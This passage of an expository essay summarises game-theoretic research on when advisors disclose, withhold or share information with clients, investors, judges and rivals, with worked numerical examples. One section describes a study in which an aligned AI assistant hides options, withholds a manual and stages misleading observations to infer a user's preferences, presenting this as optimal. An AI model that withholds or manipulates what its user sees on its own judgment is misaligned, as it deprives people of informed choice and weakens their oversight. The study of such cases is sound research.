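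The argument works only if some average of the models' payoffs matches the doctor's. If A's maker sponsored every available model, no average would match, and the doctor would have no protection. Each model must also be able to inform the doctor fully. Collina and colleagues give two results that relax this second requirement. In the first, the person honestly reports their current estimates at every step and then chooses with some randomness. This result requires only that a perfectly aligned model could teach the person the approximate value of each option. In the second, the person tries all the models and then uses only the best one, so the companies compete for the person's business. This result requires no assumption about who knows what.

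They also tested whether averages of models match people better than single models do. They took a prompt for judging 1,000 ethical scenarios, treated its answers as a person's values, and had a language model reword the prompt 100 times. The best weighted average of the reworded versions matched the original much better than any one version did. This is a weak test, because the versions were all variations on the target. A harder test compared real people's answers to opinion surveys with those of existing language models. There too, weighted averages matched people better than any single model did across a wide range of questions.

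### An aligned assistant that hides things

An advisor with exactly the client's goals may still keep the client from seeing something. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask whether the best AI assistant would ever do this to a person who receives the same payoff, when each may know things the other does not.

In one example, the person wants to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips, and asks the computer which versions are available. Only some of them work with the other software on the machine, and only the assistant knows which. The assistant can remove versions from the list but can't send a message. It does best to remove every version that won't work, so that any version the person picks will work. If two of five versions worked, a person choosing at random would succeed 40 percent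 of the time with the full list and every time with the shortened one.

The assistant doesn't need to hide versions if it can tell the person which ones work. Emmons and colleagues prove this for any situation in which messages take no time or effort and the person understands them. They expect that these conditions often won't hold in practice, because reading takes time and people misunderstand. A person who knows how the assistant edits the list also loses nothing from the hiding, since a version's absence shows that it doesn't work.

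The assistant may also interfere because the person has a secret. In a second example, someone is choosing between two computers whose main strength is their ordinary processor. The assistant will later choose a machine for this person and needs to know whether they prefer strong graphics chips. It can find out by making one of the two look like a graphics machine and watching which one the person picks. It has no reason to do this if the person can tell it what they prefer. The client therefore has a reason to confide apart from any advice they hope to receive, because an aligned advisor who lacks the secret may take wasteful or misleading steps to discover it.

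A third reason for an assistant to hide information is that people make mistakes. Suppose one of two settings is worth 0 points and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A summary says which setting is better, and a manual also says by how much. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model of error in which people choose the wrong option more often when the difference is small. Someone who reads only the summary expects the better setting to be worth 4 points and almost always chooses it, for an expected payoff of about 3.93. Someone who reads the manual and finds a difference of 1 chooses wrongly about a quarter of the time, so the expected payoff with the manual is about 3.86. An assistant that wants the best outcome for the person would therefore show only the summary.

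### Telling a better-informed rival

A client may gain even by telling someone whose interests are opposed. *Information Sharing in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, Xiong and Yang, 2023) models two investors who trade the same asset for profit. One knows its true value, v, and the other sees only a signal, v + e, where e is a random error. Other people buy and sell at random. A market maker sees the total of all orders and sets the price at the asset's expected value, so large orders push the price against whoever places them. Before trading, each investor decides whether to share what they will learn.

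If the less-informed investor shares the signal, the better-informed one can subtract v to find the error. When the error is positive, the less-informed investor is about to buy too much and push the price up for no good reason. The better-informed investor profits by selling, and the best amount to sell for this reason is half of what the less-informed investor buys. Those sales hold the price down, so the less-informed investor buys more cheaply and, knowing this, trades more boldly.

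The bolder trading hurts the better-informed investor, who now has to trade less on the true value. Total orders also carry more information, so the market maker moves the price more for each unit ordered, which makes trading more expensive for both. For example, when the value, the error and the random trades all have a variance of 1, sharing has the following effects.

| | Without sharing | With sharing |
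|---|---|---|
| Less-informed investor's order per unit of signal | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Price rise per unit ordered | 0.474 | 0.486 |
| Less-informed investor's expected profit | 0.086 | 0.114 |
| Better-informed investor's expected profit | 0.388 | 0.372 |

The less-informed investor's profit rises by 32.7 percent, and the better-informed investor's falls by 4.1 percent. Their combined profit rises by 2.6 percent. The market maker breaks even on average, so the extra profit comes from the people who trade at random.

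The better-informed investor would do best to promise to ignore the signal, but nobody would believe the promise, because using the signal is profitable once it has arrived. Goldstein and colleagues also consider a market with several well-informed investors who could make such promises binding. Each would still choose not to make the promise, even though they would all be better off if they all did.

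In this model, an investor gains by sharing a signal only if it is much less precise than the other investor's, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error. If the less-informed investor's precision is ρ, the other's must be at least 2(ρ + 1), which is four times as high when ρ = 1. The better-informed investor never shares, since two fully informed investors would compete so hard that each would earn only 0.236. Sharing a precise signal would give a rival valuable knowledge of the asset, while sharing an imprecise one mostly reveals the sharer's own mistakes.

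The model assumes the investors choose a sharing policy before they see any information, but an extension in which they decide afterward generally gives the same results. The model also assumes the shared signal is genuine, so it doesn't show that a rival should believe a tip that nobody can check.

### When the better-informed side talks

*Revealing information* (Allmis, Pin and Vega Redondo, 2026) studies a few large traders who buy an asset from its owners. One of them learns the asset's true return, and this better-informed trader is the one who may share information. Let r measure how far the asset's value exceeds the price that would hold if none of the large traders bought any. The informed trader reveals r to the others when the news is middling and keeps very good or very bad news secret.

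An example with two traders shows why. Suppose the uninformed trader, hearing nothing, expects r to be 10 and buys 10/3 units. Each trader's profit is the number of units they buy times what remains of r after both traders' purchases raise the price.

| True r | Informed trader's profit if r is shared | Informed trader's profit if r is secret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 44.4 | 69.4 |

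When r is 5, the uninformed trader would buy too much and drive up the price, so the informed trader does better by correcting the mistake. When r is 20, the uninformed trader buys too little, and the informed trader prefers not to correct this. When r is 0, the informed trader profits by selling the overpriced asset. The formula that Allmis and colleagues derive implies that, with these numbers, the informed trader shares whenever r is between 2 and 10.

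Sharing lowers the asset's price, which benefits the traders at the expense of the original owners. This explains why the result differs from a well-known one about firms that choose how much of an identical product to make. A firm in that setting does best to keep what it learns about demand secret, because sharing it would reduce the firms' uncertainty and lead them to produce more, which benefits their customers.

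### Trading secrets between rivals

Rivals may also share information to compete with someone who knows more than either of them. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Coopetition Against an Amazon*, consider two small online retailers and a giant that can predict every customer's taste. Each small retailer knows part of what determines a customer's taste. A customer buys only if at least one retailer offers the right product. The customer chooses at random among the retailers that offer it, and the chosen retailer earns a profit of 1.

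Suppose both small retailers offer the right product to 55 percent of customers, each gets it right for another 20 percent when the other does not, and both get it wrong for the last 5 percent. If they pooled their data, both would always get it right. Without the giant, a small retailer earns 1 from each customer that only it gets right, and after pooling the two split that 1. With the giant present, the small retailer expects 1/2 from such a customer, and after pooling the two together expect 2/3. Pooling then takes business from the giant and raises each small retailer's profit per customer from 0.283 to 0.333.

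Pooling works here because the retailers have equally valuable data. If one understood far more customers than the other, it would lose by sharing everything. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz show that the two could still gain if the weaker retailer shared all its data and the stronger one only some, through a neutral mediator. A stronger outside competitor usually makes sharing more attractive, but it can make sharing less attractive if the pooled data still leave some customers' tastes uncertain.

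Players can share secrets even when one player's discovery hurts the other. Blume and Park (2022), in *Quid pro quo*, describe two journalists looking for the factory that polluted a river. Each has two suspects, and only the guilty factory is on both lists. Suppose the payoff is 10 for publishing the right name first, −4 for being beaten to it, and −40 for accusing the wrong factory. Neither journalist will guess, because a guess has an expected payoff of (10 − 40)/2 = −15.

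One journalist can still gain by truthfully naming one of her suspects to the other. Half the time it is the guilty factory, and the other journalist recognizes it from his own list and publishes first. Otherwise, he doesn't recognize the name and publishes nothing. She infers from his silence that her other suspect is guilty, and publishes. Ignoring the small loss from delay, each journalist's expected payoff is (10 − 4)/2 = 3, compared with 0 if both keep quiet.

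If he has three suspects and she still has two, he goes first and names one. If she doesn't recognize it, she names one of hers in return. He has a one in three chance of finding the answer first, and his expected payoff is (10 − 4 − 4)/3, or about 0.67. He names one suspect at a time because naming two at once would give her a better chance of publishing immediately.

Blume and Park prove that rivals can always exchange information this way until one of them finds the answer, provided that the payoff for finding it is at least twice the penalty for losing. The exchange has to be gradual, and it takes more rounds when the rivals know less at the start. It also requires both sides to tell the truth about the suspects they name.

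## Predicting what the advisor passes on when evidence can be checked

Two journalists who trade suspects have to take each other's word. Checkable evidence removes that problem, but the client still has to predict which evidence the advisor will show and what the third party will conclude if the advisor shows none.

### How silence unravels

Unravelling, which led the house owners to show their repair bills, also leads sellers to replace vague statements with exact ones. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) describes a seller who knows how many apples are in a box and may say less than the truth, such as "at least six", but may not lie. A seller with seven apples would say "at least seven" to get a higher price, so buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six, and the seller does best to state the full number. This holds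 even though Grossman's seller is a monopolist who will never see these customers again, and so has the strongest reason to mislead.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) gives a short proof that covers any kind of evidence. A salesman who may withhold data but not misreport it can always report everything, so in equilibrium his report never leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of quality than the full facts justify. Estimates that follow Bayes' rule are also right on average, so if they are never too low, they can never be too high either. The buyer therefore always ends up with the estimate that the full facts justify.

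The proof covers only what matters to the investor's decision. If the investor knows that the consultant can prove a match whenever there is one, they can infer a mismatch from silence but not the secret itself, since the design could still be of either type.

Milgrom points out that his proof assumes the buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know." He also considers a buyer who has time for only a few facts. If a seller has ten test results and the buyer can look at three, the seller shows the best three, and the buyer assumes the other seven are no better than the worst of the three. An advisor can therefore hide some things from a busy third party.

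### When the third party cannot be sure that evidence exists

Unravelling stops once silence has an innocent explanation, as on the street where some dry houses had no surveyor's report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied managers who withhold earnings forecasts even though releasing them would not affect the firm's future earnings. Investors cannot tell a manager who has no forecast from one who has a bad forecast, and a manager without a forecast cannot prove that there is none.

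Suppose an advisor has evidence of a project's value, v, with probability q, and shows it only if v is at least some cutoff c. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, write the third party's estimate after silence as a weighted average. In terms of v, it is

E(v | silence) = [(1 − q) × m + q × F(c) × m_c] / [1 − q + q × F(c)].

Here m is the average value of all projects, F(c) is the share of projects worth less than c, and m_c is the average value of those projects. The first term in the numerator represents advisors who have no evidence to show, and the second represents advisors who are hiding evidence. In equilibrium, an advisor whose evidence is exactly at the cutoff does equally well by showing it or staying silent, so the estimate after silence must equal c. If v is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, this gives c = √(1 − q)/(1 + √(1 − q)).

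| Probability that the advisor has evidence | Estimate after silence | Share of advisors with evidence who show it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 59% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.96 | 0.17 | 83% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

Even when the third party is 96 percent sure that the evidence exists, one advisor in six can hide it. Advisors who hide weak evidence benefit because the third party can't tell them apart from those who have none. The third party takes this into account, and Kartik and colleagues show that no other cutoff for hiding evidence would lead to a lower estimate after silence. If advisors hid more, those who stayed silent would include some with better projects, and if they hid less, a larger share of the silent advisors would have no evidence.

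Evidence can also become outdated, as in the model of *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026), where the facts change over time. When evidence has a date, the sender shows bad evidence only once it is too old to lower the receiver's estimate of the current facts. Without a date, the sender sometimes withholds good evidence that would immediately raise that estimate.

A cost of showing evidence can have the same effect as doubt. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, treat the two as one, since having no evidence is like facing an infinite cost of showing it. If showing evidence costs k, the estimate after silence, P, satisfies

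P = E(v | v < P + k).

Suppose every advisor has evidence, k is 0.2, and v is again equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Then P is the average of the values below P + 0.2, so P is 0.2 and advisors hide every value below 0.4. If k were 0.5 or more, no advisor would show any evidence.

Any cost of disclosure prevents full disclosure if values have a floor and the cost is the same for everyone. Bertomeu and colleagues show that without a floor, everyone may still disclose if very bad outcomes are common enough. Suppose that hidden debts have no upper limit, and that sellers who owe more than any given amount owe $10,000 more than it on average. Proving the size of a debt costs $2,000. If only sellers who owed more than $50,000 stayed silent, buyers would take a silent seller to owe $60,000. A seller who owed exactly $50,000 would then pay $2,000 to prove it. The same is true at every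 other cutoff, so everyone discloses.

Silence is also weaker evidence of bad news when the cost of disclosure differs between senders and only the sender knows it. A sender with a low cost may reveal quite bad news, while one with a high cost withholds better news. When Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to companies' earnings forecasts, they found many negative surprises, which a model with the same cost for everyone would rule out.

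### The inventor's cost of exposure

In this version of the inventor example, the inventor loses k whenever the investor learns the design, perhaps because the investor also backs a competitor. The inventor can prove the design, and the consultant can prove which type the market will adopt. An inventor who tells the consultant the design also hands over the proof.

If both always publish their evidence, the investor accepts the half of projects that match, and the inventor pays k every time, for an expected payoff of 1/2 − k. If the inventor instead confides in the consultant, who shows the evidence only when there is a match, the inventor gets 1 − k half the time and 0 otherwise, or (1 − k)/2 on average.

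| | k = 0.2 | k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody shows anything | 0 | 0 |
| Both always publish | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| The inventor confides and the consultant shows only matches | 0.4 | 0.2 |

At k = 0.2, publishing is profitable but confiding is better. At k = 0.6, publishing loses money, so an inventor without a consultant would give up, while one who confides still expects a payoff of 0.2. The advantage of confiding over publishing is k/2, the cost of exposure times the chance of a mismatch. It arises only because the consultant never exposes a design that the investor would turn down.

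This arrangement is an equilibrium if k is below 1. An inventor who neither confided nor published would get 0. An inventor who published the design would get 1/2 − k, because the consultant could still persuade the investor only when there was a match. A consultant who hid a match would get 0 instead of 1. Showing only half of the evidence would not help, because a consultant with a mismatch could do the same, so the investor would assume a mismatch. The investor gains 1 by accepting a proven match and would lose 2 by accepting after silence, because the consultant is now silent only when there is a mismatch. An investor who was unsure whether the inventor had confided would still put the chance of a match after silence at no more than 1/2, and would reject.

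Only goodwill, professional duty or a contract keeps the consultant from showing the investor a mismatched design, because the consultant gets 0 from a mismatch whether or not the investor sees the design. If the consultant is careless and shows it, the inventor's payoff is back to 1/2 − k. If k is above 1, the inventor would rather lose the deal than expose the design, but the consultant would still show every match, so the inventor should tell the consultant nothing.

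Silence does no harm here only because the investor would have rejected an unproven project anyway. If the investor had been willing to accept without evidence, the inventor could have lost the deal because the investor knew that an informed consultant was present.

As with a fixed response, the inventor could get the same (1 − k)/2 without confiding if the consultant revealed the market's choice first.

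### When other people may speak

The investor may also hear from someone else, such as a second consultant with different evidence. Kartik and colleagues find that this does not change what an advisor shows if showing and hiding evidence are both free, because the advisor wants the investor to start from the most favorable estimate possible, whatever others reveal later.

This changes if showing evidence lowers the advisor's payoff, say by 0.1. Suppose the advisor's evidence puts the chance of success at 0.5, while the third party would put it at 0.4 after silence. Showing the evidence raises the estimate by 0.1, just enough to make up for the loss. If there is also a second speaker, the advisor expects that speaker's evidence to move the third party's estimate towards 0.5 even if the advisor says nothing, say to 0.45 on average. Showing the evidence then raises the expected estimate by only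 0.05, so the advisor stays silent.

The effect is reversed if the advisor is penalized for hiding evidence. In January 2015, for example, the US road safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. An advisor facing such a penalty hides evidence only if silence leaves the third party with too favorable an estimate. A second speaker would tend to correct that estimate, which makes hiding the evidence less attractive.

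A client who would be hurt by exposure can therefore expect an advisor to reveal less when others are likely to speak. The third party may be worse off for consulting a second person, even one with the opposite bias, because the first advisor may then hold back evidence that is more useful than what the second one adds.

### When free advice changes nothing

The inventor gains from having a consultant choose what to show. Che and Severinov find that a lawyer who chooses what a client shows in court may not help the client at all.

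In their model, a judge must rule for a defendant or a plaintiff. Both parties, one of them or neither may hold the evidence, s. Only the judge and the lawyers know t, the legal strength of the plaintiff's case. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1, and higher values favor the plaintiff. If either party shows s, the judge rules on s and t. If neither does, the judge rules on t and on what the judge infers about s from the silence. Nobody can prove that they have no evidence, so there is no full unravelling. A lawyer wants the client to win, charges nothing in the basic version, and learns s from the client in confidence.

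The model's full results require both parties, but the main one also holds with a single party, and the numbers are then simpler. Suppose only the defendant can hold the evidence, and does so with probability 3/4. Suppose also that s and t are independent, with every value equally likely, and that the defendant deserves to lose if s + t is above 1.

In equilibrium, a defendant without a lawyer shows the evidence if s is below 2/3. A quarter of all defendants are silent because they have no evidence, and for them s averages 1/2. Another quarter are silent because they are hiding evidence between 2/3 and 1, which averages 5/6. The average over both groups is 2/3, so the judge treats silence as if the defendant had shown evidence of 2/3, and rules for a silent defendant if t is below 1/3. A defendant should therefore show evidence below 2/3 and hide evidence above it, whatever t is.

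A lawyer knows t and can choose more finely, showing s only if s + t is below 1. This changes the choices but not the rulings.

| Evidence (s) | Strength of the plaintiff's case (t) | Defendant without a lawyer | Defendant with a lawyer | Ruling in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | Shows it | Shows it | For the defendant |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | Shows it | Stays silent | For the plaintiff |
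| 0.75 | 0.2 | Stays silent | Shows it | For the defendant |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | Stays silent | Stays silent | For the plaintiff |

The defendant without a lawyer makes mistakes in the second and third rows, but they do no harm. In the second, the defendant shows damaging evidence, but the plaintiff's case is so strong that the defendant would have lost even by staying silent. In the third, the defendant hides helpful evidence, but the plaintiff's case is so weak that the defendant wins without it. An unadvised party makes only mistakes of this kind.

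This argument assumes that the judge rules the same way on a silent defendant with or without a lawyer, which turns out to be true. When t is exactly 1/3, a lawyer shows evidence below 2/3, just as a defendant alone would, so the judge is undecided at the same point. At other values of t, the judge's estimate differs slightly, but never enough to change the ruling. For example, when t is 0.2 or 0.5, the judge puts a silent defendant's evidence at 0.65 on average if there is a lawyer, instead of 0.67.

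Che and Severinov prove the result for cases where both sides have lawyers or only one does, and for a judge who is mistaken about who has a lawyer. Their working paper, Che and Severinov (2015), *Legal Advice and Evidence with Bayesian and non-Bayesian Adjudicators*, extends it to judges who do not follow Bayes' rule. The result covers only the choice of what evidence to show, and lawyers are also useful in other ways.

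### Which assumption removes the gain

When the third party's response was fixed, advice was valuable because the best thing to show depended on what the advisor knew, as with the two pieces of evidence in Kaplow and Shavell's example. In Che and Severinov's model, the best thing to show never depends on what the advisor knows. The judge's ruling on silence depends on a single cutoff in t, which the parties correctly anticipate, and evidence that is better for the defendant at one value of t is better at every other. Silence is therefore equivalent to some fixed piece of evidence. The defendant only has to know whether the real evidence is better than this fixed piece, which doesn't require knowing t.

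To see how much depends on the cutoff, suppose instead that the court ignored t after silence and ruled for the defendant at random half the time. A defendant with s = 0.5 and no lawyer would win half the time, whether silent or not. A lawyer would show the evidence when t was below 0.5, which wins for certain, and otherwise stay silent and win half of those cases, so the defendant would win 75 percent of the time. In the model, the same defendant wins 50 percent of the time with or without a lawyer. The lawyer can still withhold evidence that would lose, but the judge also knows t and rules against silence in those cases too.

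The inventor, by contrast, loses something by showing a design that doesn't match. Suppose the investor could see which type the market will adopt, as the judge can see t. If exposure caused no loss, an inventor alone would publish the design, win whenever there was a match, and get 1/2, and a consultant could not improve on that. With an exposure loss of k = 0.2, the inventor alone gets 0.3 and the consultant raises this to 0.4. With k = 0.6, the inventor alone stays silent and gets 0, and the consultant raises this to 0.2. The consultant's advice about what to show helps only because showing a bad match lowers the inventor's payoff. Similarly, a defendant whose evidence would embarrass them or help a competitor has more use for a lawyer than the irrelevance result suggests.

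### Holding back good evidence

Che and Severinov find two exceptions to their result. One arises when a lawyer can credibly hold back good evidence if the client would win without it.

Suppose the judge believes that the defendant's lawyer never shows anything when t is below 1/2. The judge then learns nothing about the evidence from silence in those cases, since the lawyer would be silent whatever it was. The judge puts s at its average of 1/2 and rules for the defendant, because s + t is then below 1. The cutoff for silence rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The lawyer loses nothing by holding back good evidence when t is below 1/2, because the defendant wins anyway, and still shows it when t is above 1/2 and it would help.

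With the numbers above, the defendant's chance of winning rises from 50 percent to about 59 percent. A defendant who has no evidence gains the most, with the chance rising from 33 percent to 50 percent. But the rulings become less accurate. If each wrong ruling counts in proportion to how far s + t was from 1, the total error rises by about 40 percent. Che and Severinov prove that any cutoff other than the original one increases this total error.

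A lawyer who plans to withhold favorable evidence has to get the judge to believe it. Showing that evidence never hurts the client in the case at hand, so the lawyer may lose their nerve and show it. If the judge expects this, silence looks as bad as before and the cutoff stays at 1/3. A lawyer can overcome the judge's doubts by building a reputation for presenting little, for example by resting without calling a witness when the prosecution has not proved its case. It would also help if exposing evidence did some harm, because the lawyer would then have a reason to leave out evidence that the client doesn't need.

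A client can therefore benefit from a lawyer known for showing little evidence, and suffer from one known for showing too much. Each side has a reason to hire a lawyer known for showing little, but if both do, they cannot both be better off than if neither had.

### Paying for the right to say nothing

The other exception is advice that costs money, because a client can signal something by paying for a lawyer that they could not signal with a free one.

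Suppose that winning is worth $100,000 to each party, that each holds the evidence with probability 1/2 independently of the other, and that a lawyer costs $10,000. The judge can see who has a lawyer. In what Che and Severinov call the signaling equilibrium, a defendant with no evidence hires a lawyer and stays silent. A defendant with bad evidence also hires a lawyer, who shows the evidence only if the law turns out to be favorable enough. A defendant with better evidence shows it without hiring a lawyer. If only one side has a lawyer and the other shows no evidence, the judge assumes the worst about the side without a lawyer.

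The defendant who is indifferent between the two courses has s = 0.7. If he shows the evidence without a lawyer, he wins when t is below 0.3, which happens 30 percent of the time. If he hires a lawyer, then half the time the plaintiff also has the evidence and shows it, and the defendant's chance of winning is still 30 percent. Otherwise the judge sees a lawyer on each side and no evidence, and rules for the defendant if t is below 1/2, which gives him a 50 percent chance. Hiring a lawyer therefore raises his overall chance of winning to 40 percent, and the extra 10 percentage points are worth exactly the fee.

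A client with no evidence to show pays the fee for what Che and Severinov call "the right to remain silent without prejudice." Hiring a lawyer also gives some defendants an undeserved advantage. A defendant with evidence of 0.71 hires a lawyer and wins about 40 percent of the time, while one with a slightly better case, at 0.69, has no lawyer and wins 31 percent of the time.

A higher fee nonetheless makes the rulings more accurate, because it discourages people with evidence from using a lawyer to conceal it. At $25,000, everyone who has the evidence shows it and only those without it hire lawyers. When advice is free, having a lawyer is no indication of whether the client has anything to hide.

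In another equilibrium, the judge draws no conclusions from the presence of a lawyer, so nobody pays for one and the parties show the same evidence they would have shown alone. A client considering paying for an expensive advisor as a signal therefore needs some reason to think the third party will read it as one.

### Telling one of two rivals

So far there has been one third party to persuade. When there are two who affect each other, the advisor can choose whom to tell. In *Disclosing Information to Interacting Agents*, Eliaz and Forges (2012) find conditions under which it is best to tell one of them everything and the other nothing.

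Suppose the inventor licenses the design to two manufacturers for a fixed share of their combined profit. The consultant, who has seen the design, knows whether demand, d, will be 30 or 90, which are equally likely. The manufacturers choose at the same time how much to produce, and each earns d minus their total output on every unit it makes. Their combined profit is highest when total output is half of d, which is 15 or 45. They tend to produce more than that, because neither cares that its extra units reduce the other's profit.

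| Whom the consultant tells | Total output if d is 30 | Total output if d is 90 | Excess over the best output | Expected combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 40 | 25 or −5 | 800 |
| Both | 20 | 60 | 5 or 15 | 1,000 |
| Only one | 25 | 55 | 10 or 10 | 1,025 |

A manufacturer who knows nothing about d produces 20, a third of average demand. A manufacturer who alone knows d takes the other's output of 20 into account and produces 5 or 35, depending on d.

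The combined profit falls short of its maximum by the square of the excess output, so the consultant wants to minimize the average of this square. Eliaz and Forges show that, whatever the consultant reveals, the average excess is at least a sixth of average demand, or 10 in this example. All three policies in the table reach this minimum. But squaring gives large excesses more weight, so the best policy is to tell only one manufacturer, which keeps the excess at 10 whatever the demand.

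The informed manufacturer earns 625 on average and has no reason to pass the information on, since it would earn only 500 if both knew. The uninformed manufacturer earns 400, the same as if there were no consultant and neither knew, though it would rather know.

These figures assume that the consultant can commit in advance to telling only one manufacturer. Without that commitment, telling both everything is always an equilibrium, because each manufacturer can treat an incomplete report as a sign of high demand and produce more. Telling neither is not an equilibrium with these numbers, because when demand was low the consultant would be tempted to prove it privately to one manufacturer to stop it from overproducing.

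Telling only one manufacturer can also be an equilibrium when the consultant cannot commit to a policy. If there are two equally likely levels of demand and the manufacturers cannot refuse to take part, this equilibrium exists when the higher level is between about 2.6 and 5 times the lower one. Here it is 3 times. The equilibrium depends on particular beliefs about what an unexpected message means, so a consultant shouldn't count on it without a way to make the policy binding.

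A similar result holds in a game where each player is tempted to exploit the other's cooperation. Eliaz and Serrano (2010), in *Sending Information to Interactive Receivers Playing a Generalized Prisoners' Dilemma*, give an example with three equally likely situations, each with a different selfish action. If an informed planner tells the players nothing, they don't know which action is selfish, and they coordinate on one of the three. Their combined payoff is then 0, 2 or 6, depending on the situation, and averages 8/3. The planner does best by telling one player whether a particular one of the three situations holds and telling the other nothing, which raises the average to 3.

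Here the informed player's expected payoff rises from 4/3 to 2, while the uninformed player's falls from 4/3 to 1. An advisor who cares only about the total payoff would accept this, but a client whose payoff depends on the uninformed player would not.

Both results come from games in which the third parties' interests conflict. In the manufacturers' case, each wants to produce less when the other produces more. Two firms building parts for the same machine might instead each want to do more when the other does more. Eliaz and Forges suggest that in such games, an advisor who could commit in advance might do best to tell both parties everything.

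## Predicting what happens when the advisor has only its word

So far, the consultant has been able to prove a match. But a view about a market is often only an opinion, and an inventor with a half-finished design may have nothing to show either. Suppose that neither can prove anything, and that the inventor loses nothing if the investor learns the design. With proof, the inventor would get 1/2 by either confiding or publishing. Without proof, the inventor can still get 1/2, but not by confiding.

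### Two reports from people who have not conferred

Suppose the inventor and the consultant do not speak to each other. The inventor tells the investor which type the design is, and at the same time the consultant tells the investor which type the market will adopt. The investor accepts if the two reports name the same type.

Honesty is an equilibrium here. Take an inventor whose design is of type 0. The consultant's honest report is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the investor accepts half the time whether the inventor says 0 or 1. A lie changes which markets lead to acceptance but not how often the investor accepts. The same holds for the consultant, who does not know the design. The investor gains 1 by accepting when honest reports agree and would lose 2 by accepting when they differ. All three players get 1/2 on average.

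The inventor gains nothing from either lying or telling the truth, so the equilibrium is fragile. If the market adopts type 1 with probability 0.6, an inventor with a type 0 design will say it is type 1, because that raises the chance of acceptance from 40 to 60 percent.

The consultant can fix this by lying occasionally. Suppose that, when the market will adopt type 1, the consultant says 0 one time in six. The consultant then says 1 with probability 0.6 × 5/6 = 1/2, so the inventor again gains nothing by lying. The consultant doesn't mind, because the design is equally likely to be of either type. If both the inventor and the consultant report 0, the chance of a match is 0.4/0.5, or 80 percent, which is enough for the investor. The inventor still gets 1/2, while the investor's average falls from 0.5 to 0.35. This works as long as the more likely type has a probability of at most 2/3.

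### What confiding does to the consultant's word

Now suppose the inventor tells the consultant the design first. A consultant who knows the design is of type 0 will say the market wants type 0, whether or not it does. The investor expects this, learns nothing when the reports agree, and rejects, so the inventor gets 0.

For any fixed design, the investor never accepts in equilibrium, whatever language the players use. The consultant wants acceptance whether or not the market suits the design, and can say in a bad market whatever works best in a good one. The inventor doesn't know the market, so the inventor's report cannot depend on it. The investor must therefore accept mismatches exactly as often as matches. If the investor ever accepted, half of the accepted projects would be mismatches, and the investor would lose an average of 1/2 per accepted project, which is worse than always rejecting.

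The proof depends on the consultant wanting acceptance even when there is a mismatch. Suppose the consultant loses r in reputation if a project fails. If r is above 1, a consultant who sees a mismatch prefers rejection, so the investor can believe the word "match" and the inventor gets 1/2 by confiding. If r is below 1, the proof applies and the inventor gets 0. An inventor with no evidence should therefore look for a consultant whom a bad investment would hurt. Perfect alignment was the best thing an advisor could offer when the third party's response was fixed, but here the investor has no reason to believe a perfectly aligned advisor.

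Timing can also protect the consultant's credibility. Suppose the inventor can prove the design, while the consultant has only an opinion. If the inventor shows the design first, the consultant will praise the market for it, so the investor will ignore the praise. If the consultant instead writes to the investor before seeing the design, lying gains the consultant nothing. The inventor can then prove a match if there is one, and gets 1/2.

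### When the investor suspects a private conversation

An investor who receives two matching reports often can't tell whether their authors have spoken. Suppose that they have conferred with probability e. If so, their reports always match, and the design suits the market half the time. If not, they report honestly, and their reports match half the time and are then true. Matching reports therefore arrive with probability

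e + (1 − e)/2 = (1 + e)/2.

The probability that the reports match and there is a true match is e/2 + (1 − e)/2 = 1/2. The reports match with total probability (1 + e)/2, so by Bayes' rule the chance of a true match given matching reports is (1/2) / ((1 + e)/2) = 1/(1 + e). The investor needs this chance to be at least 2/3, and so accepts matching reports as long as e is no more than 1/2.

| Probability that they conferred (e) | Chance of a true match when reports agree | Inventor's average payoff | Investor's average payoff |
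|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 67% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 62.5% | 0 | 0 |

If the investor's suspicion e that the inventor has conferred is at most 1/2, an inventor who has conferred gets 1 and one who has not gets 1/2. The suspicion is correct, so a share e of inventors have conferred and the average payoff is (1 + e)/2. This average rises with e to a maximum of 3/4 at e = 1/2. Just past that point, the investor stops listening and the average drops to zero.

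Inventors' incentives push e past that point. As long as the investor accepts matching reports, a secret conversation raises an inventor's payoff from 1/2 to 1. If the conversation is free, every inventor has it, e rises to 1, and only half of matching reports reflect a true match, so the investor rejects. The inventor and consultant would both be better off if they were unable to talk, but they can't credibly promise not to, because nobody can check.

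The inventor can keep part of the gain if conferring carries a penalty x, perhaps because discovery would be embarrassing. If x is 1/2 or more, nobody confers and the inventor gets 1/2. If x is smaller, there is an equilibrium in which half the inventors confer and the investor, who is then indifferent, accepts matching reports with probability 2x. An inventor who doesn't confer gets half of 2x, and one who does gets 2x − x, so both have an expected payoff of x.

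The advisor could also tell the inventor what the market wants. Both would then know whether there is a match, and the investor could accept only if both report one, as with the two advisors who know the same fact. But the inventor and advisor could agree during their conversation to say "match" every time, and neither would gain by breaking the agreement. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) proves more generally that simultaneous reports are ineffective when the senders can talk beforehand, even though their agreements are not binding. Hearing the reports one after another does not help if all the senders are biased in the same direction, since the second can repeat what the first said.

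Conferring does not always harm the person who receives the reports. In *Designing Communication Hierarchies*, Migrow (2018) considers a manager who decides which employees talk to each other before anyone reports. Grouping employees lets some speak for others, but keeping them apart preserves uncertainty that helps keep them honest. The manager does best to group employees with similar biases. In the inventor's case only the effect on honesty matters, since the inventor and the consultant are honest only because neither knows what the other knows.

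### Passing a message through an interested intermediary

When the decision is a matter of degree, the collapse can be partial, because an intermediary with their own interests can still pass on some information.

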